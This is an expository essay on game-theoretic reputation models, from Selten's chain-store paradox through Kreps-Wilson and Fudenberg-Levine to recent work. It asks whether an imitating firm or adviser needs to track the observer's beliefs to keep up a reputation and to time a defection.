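# Does Sustaining an Imitated Reputation Require Modeling the Observer's Beliefs?

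## Reputation games and what an imitator might need to know

In game theory, a reputation game has a self-interested player, the imitator, who gains by behaving like someone committed to a fixed course of action. An observer (one customer, or a succession of them) watches him and updates her belief about whether he is self-interested or committed. Suppose two firms have both done good work for years. One owner would never do anything else, whatever it cost him. The other would cheat on any order where cheating was profitable, but so far it hasn't been, because customers who expect bad work buy less. A customer can't tell the two firms apart from their records. The imitator might be able to keep up his reputation by copying the honest firm, without knowing what the customer believes. But he would like to cheat eventually, and the best time to do so may depend on how much trust he has built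 up.

In the MIT lecture *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) defines a player's reputation as his opponents' belief about what type of player he is. To sustain a reputation, then, is to keep their belief as he wants it. Whether he must model that belief to do so depends on what his choices have to respond to, and the formal models let us say this fairly exactly.

### The chain-store paradox

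The theory grew out of a puzzle about deterrence that the economist Reinhard Selten set out in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), a working paper published in 1978. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) retells it in detail. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and in each town one local competitor could open a rival shop. The competitors decide one after another, and everyone sees every decision. When a competitor enters, the chain store either shares the market or starts a price war. The store earns 5 in a town where nobody enters, 2 where it shares and 0 where it fights. The competitor does best if he enters and the store shares, and worst if he enters and the store fights.

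Fighting early looks profitable. If the store fights the first seven entrants and the next nine competitors stay away out of fear, it earns 45 from those nine towns alone, as Trockel points out, compared with 40 from sharing peacefully in all twenty.

Backward induction, which solves a game from its last move to its first, gives a different answer. In the twentieth town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it will share, and the twentieth competitor, who knows this, enters. In the nineteenth town, fighting would be worthwhile only if it kept the twentieth competitor out, but he will enter anyway, so the store shares there too. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town, so every competitor enters and the store never fights. Wolitzky explains why this is called a paradox by imagining a game with 1,000 entrants in which the store has fought each of the first 100.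 Under backward induction, number 101 should still enter, even though the prediction that the store will share has failed 100 times. Selten did not expect well-informed people to follow backward induction in this game, and he thought a theory of limited rationality would have to explain why.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, restated the game with letters in place of numbers. The chain store becomes a monopolist who faces a succession of entrants, with these payoffs in each market:

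| What happens in the market | Monopolist gets | Entrant gets |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | a (above 1) | 0 |
| Entrant enters, monopolist acquiesces | 0 | b (between 0 and 1) |
| Entrant enters, monopolist fights | −1 | b − 1 |

Fighting lowers the monopolist's payoff by 1 compared with acquiescing, but keeping an entrant out of a single market is worth more than that. If the entrant puts the probability of a fight at f, her expected payoff from entering is b − f, so she stays out when f is larger than b.

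### A small chance of a committed player

Two papers blocked the induction by making the entrants slightly unsure whom they face. Kreps and Wilson supposed that the monopolist might have different payoffs from the ones in the table. A "strong" monopolist gets 0 from fighting and −1 from acquiescing, so he prefers to fight. The "weak" monopolist has the ordinary payoffs, and he is the imitator. Milgrom and Roberts (1981), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, published in 1982 as a companion article in the same journal issue, left the payoffs alone. Their entrants allow for a small chance that the firm isn't choosing at all and simply follows a behavioural rule, such as fighting every entrant. Both papers therefore include a commitment type, a possible kind of player who follows one fixed rule whatever the consequences for him. The observer's prior is the probability she gives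 to facing this type before she has seen anything.

The prior can be tiny. With b at one half, Kreps and Wilson found that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a strong monopolist keeps entrants out as long as more than ten markets remain, because the weak monopolist would certainly fight to protect his reputation. Near the end, his play becomes partly random. Milgrom and Roberts counted the entries that a firm would face if it always fought. In their example, even the entrant with the poorest alternatives can earn elsewhere three quarters of what peaceful entry would bring her. If the doubt is about one in a thousand, at most four entrants will test the firm, however many markets there are. The limit is nine at one in a million and fourteen at one in a billion.

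The doubt removes common knowledge, the condition in which everyone knows the monopolist's payoffs, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Selten's induction requires every level of this knowledge. Milgrom and Roberts stress that in his original game a string of fights can't shake an entrant's confidence, because she has no other theory of the firm for the fights to support. Once she has an alternative theory, she can treat the firm's past behaviour as evidence for it.

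The effect of a small doubt depends on what the doubt is about. Wolitzky observes that a small chance that the monopolist always accommodates would change nothing. Kreps and Wilson suspected that an analyst could get any outcome he wanted from such a game by picking the small uncertainty cleverly enough, and they admitted that game theory offers no way to choose which uncertainty to use.

### The product-choice game

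The firm from the opening paragraph fits a second game better. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, a survey of the field, use it as their leading example. In each period a firm chooses high or low effort while a new customer chooses between a customized product and a standard one. In each cell the firm's payoff comes first and the customer's second:

| | Customer buys customized | Customer buys standard |
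|---|---|---|
| Firm makes high effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm makes low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any period, low effort earns the firm 1 more than high effort, whatever the customer buys, so the firm is tempted to cheat. It has a reason to resist because it earns 2 more when the customer buys the customized product instead of the standard one. Her payoffs imply that she prefers the customized product only if she believes the probability of high effort is above one half.

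If the game is played once, the firm exerts low effort, customers buy the standard product, and the firm gets 1. If the game is repeated forever and customers know the firm's type, any average payoff from 1 to 2 is possible in equilibrium, provided the firm's discount factor (the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives the next period's payoff relative to this one's) is near 1. In some of those equilibria the firm works hard because one lapse would end the customers' goodwill, and economists often describe this as maintaining a reputation. Mailath and Samuelson call this the interpretive approach and point out that the word "reputation" adds nothing to the formal analysis there. Because customers already know the firm's type, even a hundred periods of high effort give them no more reason to expect high effort than they had on the first day.

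Their survey focuses on the approach that began with the 1982 papers. In this approach, the customer assigns some positive probability to the firm being a type that always makes high effort, and a patient firm can then count on a payoff close to 2. A player who wants to build up a reputation, or to exploit it, therefore wants to manipulate other people's beliefs about his type. The question of what he must know about those beliefs properly arises only in this approach, because in the interpretive approach the observer has no belief about types for him to track.

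### How the observer updates

Bayes' rule specifies how a belief should change with evidence. If the commitment type always makes high effort, then after the customer sees high effort, her new probability that the firm is committed, called her posterior, equals her old one divided by the probability she had given to seeing high effort.

Suppose a customer starts with a 10% prior that the firm is committed and thinks a self-interested firm would exert high effort 40% of the time. Her probability of high effort is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.46. This is below one half, so she buys the standard product. The firm exerts high effort anyway, which raises the posterior that it is committed to 0.10 / 0.46, or about 22%. If the next customer sees this and still expects high effort from a self-interested firm 40% of the time, she puts the chance of high effort at about 53% and buys the customized product.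 A single instance of low effort would have permanently reduced the posterior to zero, because the committed firm never exerts low effort.

The customer's posterior in that example depends on the 40%, which is her belief about how the imitator himself behaves. If she had thought a self-interested firm never makes high effort, a single good order would have taken her from 10% to certainty that the firm is committed. If she had thought a self-interested firm always copies the committed one, she would have expected high effort from both and learned nothing from it. Her posterior would have stayed at 10%, but she would still have bought the customized product. So one good order can leave the posterior at 10%, 22% or 100%, and a firm that looks only at its own record can't tell which. The last case also illustrates Wolitzky's point that steady copying convinces observers that the player will go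 on behaving as he has, which is enough for his payoff even if it doesn't convince them that he is committed.

### Five things the imitator might know

"Knowing what the customers think" runs several kinds of knowledge together, and a player can have some without the others.

The most basic thing an imitator might need to know is which behaviour to copy. The natural candidate is the Stackelberg action, the one the player would most like to be known to be committed to, given that the observer will respond in her own best interest. This is fighting in the chain-store game and high effort in the product-choice game. If the observer were sure the player would take this action, he would get the commitment payoff, which is *a* for the monopolist and 2 for the firm. A player can work out which action to copy from the two tables, or he can notice that an honest firm is doing well. Copying helps him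 only if the observer initially gives the commitment type some chance, but he can benefit without knowing that she does.

An imitator might also need to know how the observer responds to a given expectation. The customer buys the customized product when she expects high effort with a probability above one half, and the entrant stays out when she expects a fight with a probability above b. This is knowledge about the observer's mind in a weak sense, because an imitator could know how she would act on any given expectation without knowing what she expects now.

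The observer's prior is the probability she starts with, the 10% or the one in a thousand. The 1982 models give it to the imitator. Milgrom and Roberts state that the initial probabilities are common knowledge, but an appendix to their paper has an example in which the imitator is less well informed. An established firm with no taste for fighting faces two entrants in turn. It can't tell whether the second entrant knows that it has no taste for fighting or is in doubt, so it gives each possibility a probability of one half. Fighting the first entrant lowers its payoff by 0.2. The fight keeps the second entrant out, which is worth 1, only if he is in doubt. Fighting is therefore worth 0.3 on average, so the firm is willing to do it. The first entrant stays out, although he knows that the firm would rather share the market. The firm represents the second entrant's belief and acts on the odds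 of what it might be, without knowing which belief he holds.

The imitator needs more information to compute the observer's current posterior: the prior, the record she has seen, and the probabilities she assigned to a self-interested player's actions at each step (the 40% in the example). A belief-based rule uses this posterior to choose an action, for instance "make low effort once the customer is 90% sure of me".

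Finally, an imitator might need to know when the game ends. The chain store knows from the calendar that the twentieth town is the last, and it has no reason to fight there. A monopolist who fights until four markets are left and then stops is using a history-based rule, one that takes only visible past events or the date as inputs, and he can follow it without considering anyone's beliefs. But he may have needed the prior to pick the right date to stop. The endless version of the product-choice game has no final date, so a firm that wants to time its defection (its first departure from the behaviour it has been copying) has to use something else.

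Modeling the observer's beliefs, in the sense that matters here, means representing the third or the fourth item, her prior or her posterior. Predicting what she will do is a weaker requirement. A shopkeeper may have learned that customers forgive one late delivery and leave after two, and he can act on that for a lifetime without ever asking what they take him for. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that players in games like Selten's should reason in just this way: put a subjective probability on every later choice in the game, and then work backwards as in a one-person decision problem. Milgrom and Roberts accept that this can produce the same conduct. A firm with more or less arbitrary guesses about the entrants would fight if, say, it thought that they expect past behaviour to repeat itself. (That particular guess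 concerns what entrants expect, but a bare forecast that they stay away after a fight would serve as well.)

Kreps and Wilson objected that Rosenthal's forecasts are ad hoc because he doesn't explain where the probabilities come from. They conceded in the same passage that their own assumptions about what entrants know are also ad hoc. The objection is fair against a theorist who wants to derive the entrants' behaviour. It has less force against an imitator, who may have years of past entrants to learn from and needs only a forecast that works. The 1982 models also don't establish that an imitator must model entrants' beliefs. They were built to explain why entrants stay out, and they assume that the monopolist knows the payoffs, the prior and the number of markets, which leaves open how much of this knowledge he could do without.

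## The view that copying the committed behaviour is enough

The case for copying rests mostly on one theorem. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a long-run player who faces a succession of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees all earlier play. They proved that if these opponents give any positive probability to a type that always takes the Stackelberg action, the self-interested player has a guaranteed minimum payoff in every Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only his own). This minimum approaches the commitment payoff as his discount factor approaches 1. The proof calculates what he would earn by copying the commitment type forever.

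### Counting the customer's surprises

*Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (Dalkıran and Yüksel, 2016) uses the product-choice game to explain the argument. Customers start with a 1% prior that the firm is the type that always makes high effort. The firm is in fact self-interested, but it makes high effort in every period, and each customer can see all the earlier effort levels.

A customer who buys the standard product must think that the probability of high effort, p, is at most one half. Let μ be her current posterior. The firm makes high effort, so by Bayes' rule the next customer's posterior is μ/p. Since p is at most one half, the posterior at least doubles every time a customer turns down the customized product and the firm makes high effort anyway.

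In all other periods the posterior stays the same or rises, because dividing it by a probability can't make it smaller. Six doublings take it from 0.01 to 0.64, and a seventh would take it to 1.28, which is impossible for a probability. So if the firm never lapses, at most six customers choose the standard product. They needn't come at the start or in a row.

The firm earns 0 when it exerts high effort and the customer buys the standard product, and 2 when she buys the customized one. In the worst case, all six bad periods come at the beginning, where discounting gives them the most weight. The firm's average payoff is then 2δ⁶, where δ is its discount factor, or about 1.88 when δ is 0.99. The firm can choose constant high effort in any equilibrium, and its equilibrium strategy must do at least as well, so its equilibrium payoff is at least 1.88.

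Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, a set of MIT lecture slides, gives the general form. If the player always takes the copied action, the number of periods in which the observer gives that action a probability of π or less can't exceed ln μ₀ / ln π, where μ₀ is the prior. In the example, ln 0.01 / ln 0.5 is about 6.6, which again allows six. The logarithm grows slowly, so even a very small prior leaves a patient firm with a good floor:

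| Prior that the firm is committed | Most standard purchases possible | Floor at δ = 0.9 | Floor at δ = 0.99 | Floor at δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1.46 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| 1% | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 0.77 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| One in a million | 19 | 0.27 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

A floor below 1 is worthless, because the firm can always get at least 1 by making low effort.

The counting argument shows why the firm doesn't need to know whether one good order has left the customer's posterior at 10%, 22% or 100%, as in the earlier example. Whatever she believes about the firm's conduct, either the firm gets the sale or its reputation improves. Its rule, "make high effort", doesn't depend on her posterior, her prior or even the date.

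The customers' other beliefs hardly matter either. Mailath and Samuelson emphasize that the floor depends on the prior only through the probability of the type that the firm copies, so customers may also give a lot of weight to other, quite crazy types. Wolitzky adds that the players needn't be in equilibrium. The firm still gets its floor if customers respond in their own best interest to some strategy they attribute to the self-interested firm, even a wrong one, and the firm responds in its own best interest to what they do.

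As Wolitzky points out, the theorem guarantees that the player earns at least as much as he would by always taking the Stackelberg action, but not that he takes it in every period of every equilibrium. So none of this describes what a self-interested firm will do. Li and Pei (2020), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Reputation Games*, treat how often a patient player takes each action as a separate problem.

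### Noisy signals, and signals the imitator can't see

Customers rarely observe effort directly. Suppose they instead read reviews, which are good two thirds of the time after high effort and one third of the time after low effort. High effort now sometimes earns a bad review, so the posterior can fall even while the firm copies faithfully, and the doubling count no longer works. Fudenberg and Levine extended their result to such games in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) and added an upper limit on the player's payoff. Their proof used fairly advanced probability theory. Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, found a shorter proof based on relative entropy, which measures how far a forecast is from the truth.

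Let p(x) be the true probability of an outcome x, and q(x) the probability that a forecaster gives it. The relative entropy of q with respect to p is

d(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ],

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes and the logarithm is the natural one. In words: take the ratio of the true probability to the forecast probability for each outcome, take its logarithm, and average these logarithms using the true probabilities. The result is zero if the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise. Someone who gives a probability of one half to an event that is certain to happen makes an error of log 2, or about 0.69.

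Mailath and Samuelson give an accessible version of Gossner's proof. Suppose the firm makes high effort in every period. The customers' forecast of the whole sequence of reviews puts weight μ₀ on the forecast that would be right for a committed firm, and the remaining weight on some other forecast. A firm that copies perfectly produces reviews with the same probabilities as a committed firm, so for any sequence x, the customers' probability q(x) is at least μ₀ times the true probability p(x). The ratio p(x)/q(x) is therefore at most 1/μ₀, and the average of its logarithm is at most −log μ₀.

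Relative entropy also adds up over time. The error in forecasting a whole sequence of reviews equals the sum of the expected errors in forecasting each review from the ones before it. This gives

total expected prediction error over all periods ≤ −log μ₀.

For a prior of 1%, the limit is about 4.6 over the infinite future. When customers see effort directly, each customer who buys the standard product makes an error of at least 0.69. Dividing 4.6 by 0.69 gives 6.6, the same answer as before.

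With reviews, the errors are much smaller. A customer who gives high effort a probability of one half also gives a good review a probability of one half, when the true probability is two thirds. Her error is only about 0.057, so customers could make as many as 81 standard purchases on average before they are persuaded. At a discount factor of 0.99, the firm's floor drops below 1 and is no use to it. At 0.999, it is about 1.84.

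Noise lowers the minimum payoff a firm can secure through reputation, but it can lower what the firm would earn without a reputation even more. Mailath and Samuelson consider the same review probabilities in a game where customers are certain that the firm is self-interested and everyone can see what customers buy. The only equilibrium outcome is low effort forever, and the firm earns 1. If customers have a small doubt about the firm's type, a patient enough firm earns at least 1.75.

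Gossner's proof doesn't require the firm to see the reviews. Mailath and Samuelson note that the argument carries over immediately to private signals, provided that these depend only on the firm's own actions, and Dalkıran and Yüksel describe Gossner's model as one that allows private signals on both sides. Suppose customers trade reviews on a forum that the firm can't read. The firm couldn't follow a belief-based rule, because it couldn't compute the customers' posterior even if it knew their prior and could apply Bayes' rule. But if it makes high effort every time, it has the same floor on its payoff as before. This is probably the best evidence for the view that copying suffices, since the imitator gets close to the commitment payoff without the information it would need to model the observer's current belief.

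Copying can benefit a firm even when public evidence keeps exposing it as an imitator. Mailath and Samuelson report an analysis by Hu (2013), building on Wiseman (2009), in which everyone sees a public clue about the firm's type each period, whatever the firm does. Customers would eventually learn from the clues alone that the firm is self-interested. But if they therefore come to expect low effort, high effort surprises them and sharply raises their posterior probability that the firm is committed. By the formula Mailath and Samuelson give, a very patient firm is still guaranteed a payoff of about 1.77 if each clue is right 60% of the time. The guarantee falls to about 1.02 at 70% and disappears above 78%.

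Fudenberg, Levine and Gossner asked which of a patient player's many possible equilibrium payoffs remain possible when there is a small doubt about his type. They proved bounds on those payoffs and made no claim about what the player has to represent in his mind. Concluding that an imitator can do without a model of the observer therefore goes a step beyond their results. I think the step is sound for an imitator who is content with the lower bound, but the theorems don't show how much more he could get by knowing the observer's belief.

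### What the imitator still has to know

The most profitable behaviour to copy depends on the observer's payoffs. In Mailath and Samuelson's example, a firm could copy a type that always makes high effort, but it would earn more by copying one that makes high effort at random two thirds of the time. Customers who were sure of this frequency would still buy the customized product, and the firm's average payoff would be 2⅓ instead of 2. A frequency just above one half would be more profitable still, but below one half customers would stop buying the customized product. An imitator who wants to copy the most profitable type therefore has to know the customers' cutoff.

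It is also harder to establish a reputation for being that type. Two thirds is close to one half, so a customer who isn't yet persuaded makes an error of only about 0.057 per period, even if she sees effort directly. With a 1% prior on this type, the firm might again have to wait through 81 standard purchases. But the firm can know the cutoff without knowing her prior or posterior.

Copying also works only if the observer cares about the player's behaviour rather than his underlying traits. Wolitzky gives the example of a restaurant whose customers want a cook who is both talented and hard-working. Years of hard work will convince them that he will keep working hard, but they may still doubt his talent. Wolitzky cites a 2020 result by Pei that the player isn't generally guaranteed his commitment payoff in games of this kind. Some conditions restore the guarantee, and the restaurant example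 meets them because hard work there is also a sign of talent.

The table of floors shows why patience matters, but the imitator also has to survive the wait. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) deals with games that can end early, as when a successful currency attack topples a central bank. The counting argument treats six bad periods as a small loss to a patient firm. If four bad periods would bankrupt the firm, it never earns the later profits, and the floor no longer holds.

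Finally, the observer has to start with some nonzero probability that the player is the commitment type, since a prior of zero stays at zero however often it doubles. The size of the prior also affects whether copying is worth starting.

### The customer who never buys

The counting argument needs the observer to see what the imitator does. In the purchase game, which Mailath and Samuelson take from the 1989 paper, she may not. The customer first decides whether to buy, and the firm chooses its effort only if she does:

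| What happens | Firm gets | Customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Customer doesn't buy | 0 | 0 |
| Customer buys, firm makes high effort | 1 | 1 |
| Customer buys, firm makes low effort | 2 | −1 |

If the customer expects high effort with probability p, her expected payoff from buying is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so she buys only if p is above one half. Suppose her prior that the firm is committed to high effort is 1%, and she expects a self-interested firm to cheat most of the time. She doesn't buy, and the firm has no order to fill. The next customer sees only that nobody bought, which would have happened with either kind of firm, so her posterior is still 1% and she doesn't buy either.

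In Gossner's terms, these customers make no prediction errors, because they expect to see no purchase and they see none. Their opinion of the firm's effort may be badly wrong, but they never get evidence against it. In one equilibrium, the firm earns 0 forever even though customers give the honest type a positive probability. Fudenberg and Levine qualified their theorem for games in which the players don't move at the same time, because different strategies can then look the same to the observer.

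The chain-store game has the same order of moves, yet the monopolist doesn't have this problem. An entrant who stays out doesn't learn whether the monopolist would have fought, but he wants her to stay out. If she enters, he can fight, and later entrants see it. In the purchase game, the firm loses business when customers don't buy, and then it has no chance to show how it behaves.

A better model of the customer's beliefs wouldn't help this firm. Even if the owner knew that her posterior was 1%, she still wouldn't order. To get an order, he would need a move that the game doesn't include, such as giving away a free sample.

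### An observer who stays for the whole game

The customers discussed so far buy only once, so each cares only about the effort on her own order. An observer who will return also has to consider how the imitator will react to what she does today. Copying can convince her that he will keep taking the same action as long as she behaves as she has, but it can't show her what he would do if she behaved differently.

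Mailath and Samuelson adapt an example from Schmidt (1993) in which this ruins the imitator. He chooses a row and the observer chooses a column, with his payoff first (the −7 is one of a range of values that they allow):

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −7, 9 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

He wants her to think he is committed to Top, because her best response to Top is Left, which would give them both 10. She believes there is an 80% chance that he is self-interested, a 10% chance that he always plays Top, and a 10% chance that he is an enforcer. An enforcer plays Top as long as she alternates between Left and Right, and switches to Bottom forever if she stops.

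In the equilibrium they describe, she alternates, and her average payoff is about 9.5. If she switched to Left for good, she would get 10 from the self-interested player and from the type that always plays Top, but at most 1 from the enforcer. Her average would be at most 9.1, so she keeps alternating. The imitator plays Top in every period, as the copying view recommends, and his payoffs of 10 and −7 average about 1.5. More copying wouldn't change this, because all three kinds of player would have played Top. She is already certain that he will play Top, but she still doesn't dare to play her best response in every period.

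Schmidt found a class of games in which copying works against a long-lived observer, provided that the imitator is much more patient than the observer. In these games, the copied action already holds the observer to her minmax payoff, the lowest payoff that an opponent can force on her if she responds as well as she can. She has no worse punishment to fear, so she gives her best response once she expects the action. Fighting in the chain-store game has this property, because an entrant who is sure of a fight gets 0 by staying out, and nobody can push her below 0. High effort in the product-choice game lacks it, because a customer who expects high effort gets 3 and the firm could hold her to 1.

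In *Reputation in perturbed repeated games*, Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas proved a lower bound on the equilibrium payoff of a player who might be committed to any single action. The bound holds whatever other types the observer considers possible, but it is generally lower than the one for short-lived observers. No higher bound holds in all equilibria.

If the two players are equally patient, copying the committed behaviour may not be enough even when they share interests. Wolitzky describes a result by Cripps and Thomas (1997) for a game in which both players get 1 if they both choose B and 0 otherwise, and each has a small chance of being committed to B. There are equilibria in which both earn almost nothing, even though either could repeatedly choose B to try to persuade the other to do the same. A more patient observer has to be more convinced before she must respond, and the time it takes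 to convince her grows in proportion to the imitator's patience.

Noise can help the imitator here, although it hurt him with short-lived customers. Wolitzky explains that if every signal can follow every action, the observer occasionally sees how the player reacts to all sorts of events, including ones that would otherwise never occur. She can then learn his whole strategy and stop fearing a hidden punishment. A player who is much more patient than she is can again secure his commitment payoff by dividing the game into blocks of periods and repeating the same plan for reacting to signals in each block. This is more demanding than making high effort every day, but the plan still depends only on visible events.

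## The view that timing the defection needs the observer's posterior

A copying firm can't tell from the floor on its payoff when to stop and take the extra profit from cheating. Other models describe the imitator's behavior period by period, and in most of them his best action changes with the observer's posterior. This is the main support for the view that he has to know the posterior.

### The last few markets of the chain-store game

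Kreps and Wilson worked out the whole equilibrium of their game. Number the entrants backwards, so that entrant 1 is the last, and let p be the probability that entrant n gives to the monopolist being strong. A strong monopolist always fights. A weak one responds to entry as follows:

- Against entrant 1, he acquiesces.
- Against any earlier entrant, he fights for certain if p is at least bⁿ⁻¹.
- If p is below bⁿ⁻¹, he fights with probability (1 − bⁿ⁻¹)p / ((1 − p)bⁿ⁻¹).

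Entrant n stays out if the posterior p is above bⁿ and enters if it is below. If p equals bⁿ, she is indifferent and stays out with probability 1/a. A single acquiescence lowers p to zero permanently. Every later entrant then enters and the monopolist earns nothing more, so he can defect only once.

The formula for the fighting probability makes the posterior after a fight bⁿ⁻¹, exactly the level at which the next entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out. The strong monopolist always fights and the weak one fights with the stated probability, so the overall chance of a fight is p/bⁿ⁻¹. By Bayes' rule, the posterior after a fight is p divided by that chance, or bⁿ⁻¹.

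Kreps and Wilson trace the game for a prior of 0.1 and b at one half:

| Entrants left | Posterior | What the entrant does | What the weak monopolist does if she enters | Posterior after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.1 | Stays out | Fights for certain | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | Stays out | Fights with probability 7/9 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | Enters | Fights with probability 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 2, after a fight | 1/4 | Randomizes | Fights with probability 1/3 | 1/2 |
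| 1, after two fights | 1/2 | Randomizes | Acquiesces | – |

The first entry comes when three entrants are left. Entrant 3 expects a fight with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, which is less than one half, so entering is worth 0.1 to her. If the monopolist gives in, entrants 2 and 1 also enter. If he fights, entrant 2 may stay out, but the posterior then stays at 1/4, which is too low to deter entrant 1.

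The weak monopolist can't settle on a definite answer to entrant 3. If everyone expected him to give in, a fight would prove that he was strong, both remaining entrants would stay away, and he would gain 2a for a cost of 1. He would therefore fight. If everyone expected him to fight, a fight would teach the entrants nothing. The posterior would stay at 0.1, entrant 2 would come in anyway, and he would have paid 1 for nothing. He would therefore give in. Only a mixture avoids both contradictions, and the right mixture depends on p. (Whenever he mixes, both actions earn him the same, which limits what he can gain by calculating the odds.)

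The best support for the view that timing needs the posterior comes from changing only the prior. If the sixth entrant from the end comes in, and nobody has entered before her, the weak monopolist's response depends on the prior the entrants started with. At 10%, he fights her for certain. At 1%, he gives in about two times out of three. His record and the date are the same in both cases, so he can't tell from them whether to fight.

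Kreps and Wilson state that every sequential equilibrium with plausible beliefs produces this same play, unless the prior equals a power of b. In a sequential equilibrium, each player's plan is optimal at every point, given beliefs that fit the strategies. The entrants' beliefs are plausible if replacing an acquiescence with a fight never makes the monopolist look weaker.

If entrants can hold implausible beliefs, the imitator also has to know how they interpret his actions. In one of Kreps and Wilson's examples, there are two entrants, b is one half, and the prior is 2/3. Entrant 2 moves first and enters, and the monopolist acquiesces even if he is strong. The last entrant would take a fight as a sign of weakness, so she would enter after a fight and stay out otherwise. An imitator who fought because strong monopolists are supposed to fight would therefore cause the entry he wanted to prevent.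 Kreps and Wilson don't find this equilibrium sensible, because a strong monopolist seems at least as likely as a weak one to deviate by fighting.

The timing problem also disappears if the monopolist is impatient enough. If his discount factor per period is below 1/(a + 1), he loses more from one fight than he would gain from keeping out every later entrant, so he gives in at the first entry whatever the entrants believe.

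### When both sides have something to prove

In the second half of their paper, Kreps and Wilson let the monopolist face a single entrant repeatedly, and they make him unsure about her too. With some probability she is strong, meaning she gains from entering even if he fights. A weak entrant wants him to think she is strong so that he gives up fighting her.

The result is a war of attrition, in which each side takes losses to hold out and hopes that the other will quit first. A strong monopolist always fights and a strong entrant always enters. A weak player chooses a date to give in if the other hasn't already. The state of the game is now a pair of beliefs, p and q, where p is the entrant's probability that the monopolist is strong and q is the monopolist's probability that the entrant is strong.

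The calculation is simpler if play is continuous. Let t be the time remaining. Holding out costs the weak monopolist 1 per unit of time, and if the entrant gives in he earns *a* per unit of time until the end, or at in total. He is willing to randomize only if she gives in at the rate 1/(at), because his expected gain per unit of time then exactly covers his cost. In the same way, holding out costs the weak entrant 1 − b per unit of time and winning is worth bt to her, so the monopolist must give in at the rate (1 − b)/(bt). Each player who holds out looks stronger, and these two rates make the beliefs climb together along the curve

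q = pᶜ, where c = b / (a(1 − b)).

The climb ends at the point where both p and q equal 1. A weak player has certainly given in by then.

Suppose *a* is 2 and *b* is one half, so that *q* is the square root of *p* on the curve. If the entrant thinks there is a 10% chance that the monopolist is strong, *p* is 0.1 and the matching *q* is about 0.32. If the monopolist thinks there is a 20% chance that the entrant is strong, she has the weaker reputation. A weak entrant then gives in immediately with some probability, and if she enters, *q* jumps to 0.32. If he instead thinks the chance is 50%, he has the weaker reputation. A weak monopolist then gives in immediately with probability 2/3, and a fight raises *p* to 0.25. So even a monopolist who knows exactly what the entrant thinks of him can't decide whether to hold out until he compares it with what he thinks of her.

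Kreps and Wilson found that this contest requires two players who both play in later rounds. If identical entrants each play only once, the first has little reason to bluff. If she is weak, she nearly always stays out, and the weak monopolist will often fight the first few entries to deter weak entrants.

### Informants who spend their credibility

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser becomes credible by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information, and even a hostile adviser may do so for a while. Sobel also describes when a hostile adviser benefits from exploiting that trust with a false report. A false report gains him nothing if nobody believes it, so the value of defecting depends on his credibility at that moment.

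If the adviser's information is perfect, a false report reveals that he lied. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to insiders and market gurus whose private information is noisy. An honest guru is sometimes wrong, so the public can't be sure whether a bad forecast was a lie or a mistake. Opportunists can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without being fully found out.

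Suppose an honest guru is right 80% of the time, while an opportunist reverses his forecast half the time and so is right 50% of the time. If investors are 60% sure that a guru is honest, one wrong forecast lowers their confidence to 37.5%, and a correct forecast after that raises it to about 49%. With perfect information, the first lie would have reduced it to zero. In the noisy case, investors' trust in the opportunist rises and falls, and he has to decide repeatedly whether to exploit it.

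*Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) shows in more detail how such a player behaves. One of its examples is a health agency that can warn the public about an infectious disease. The public wants to take precautions only when the risk is high, but the agency always wants precautions. The committed type of agency always warns when the risk is high and gives a false warning on a fixed fraction of the other days. The public later learns whether each warning was justified.

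Suppose the risk is high on 30% of days, and a committed agency gives false warnings on 20% of low-risk days. People will heed a warning if they think it is at least as likely to be true as false, which allows false warnings on up to 3/7 of low-risk days, or about 43%. How often a self-interested agency can lie and still be heeded depends on its reputation. If the public is sure that the agency is self-interested, the limit is 43%. If the public thinks there is a 50% chance that it is committed, the limit is about 66%. Once the public is more than about 71% sure that it is committed, people will heed every warning, even if they expect a self-interested agency to lie at every opportunity.

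Mathevet and colleagues describe the sender's best equilibrium, in which he always lies when his reputation is very high, and the receiver trusts him anyway. At lower reputations he randomizes between telling the truth, which improves his reputation, and lying, which lowers it. In their computations, he is nearly always less likely to tell the truth when his reputation is better. In the example, an agency with a reputation of 80% falls to about 44% after a false warning, and at that level it would no longer be believed if it lied every time.

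They also point out that the copying strategy behind Fudenberg and Levine's bound can't be an equilibrium here. If the public expected a self-interested agency to copy the committed one exactly, no warning would change its reputation, so the agency would lose no reputation by lying.

*Trust and Betrayals* (Pei 2020) shows the same pattern in a model with no commitment type. Every seller would rather make low effort once a buyer trusts her, and buyers are unsure only about how much high effort costs her. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, higher-cost sellers imitate the lowest-cost seller. A higher-cost seller cheats for certain when buyers are almost sure that she has the lowest cost. Otherwise, while buyers are still learning, she mixes between cheating and high effort. The lowest-cost seller also cheats occasionally, so a lapse doesn't prove that a seller has a higher cost, and a higher-cost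 seller can rebuild her reputation after using some of it up.

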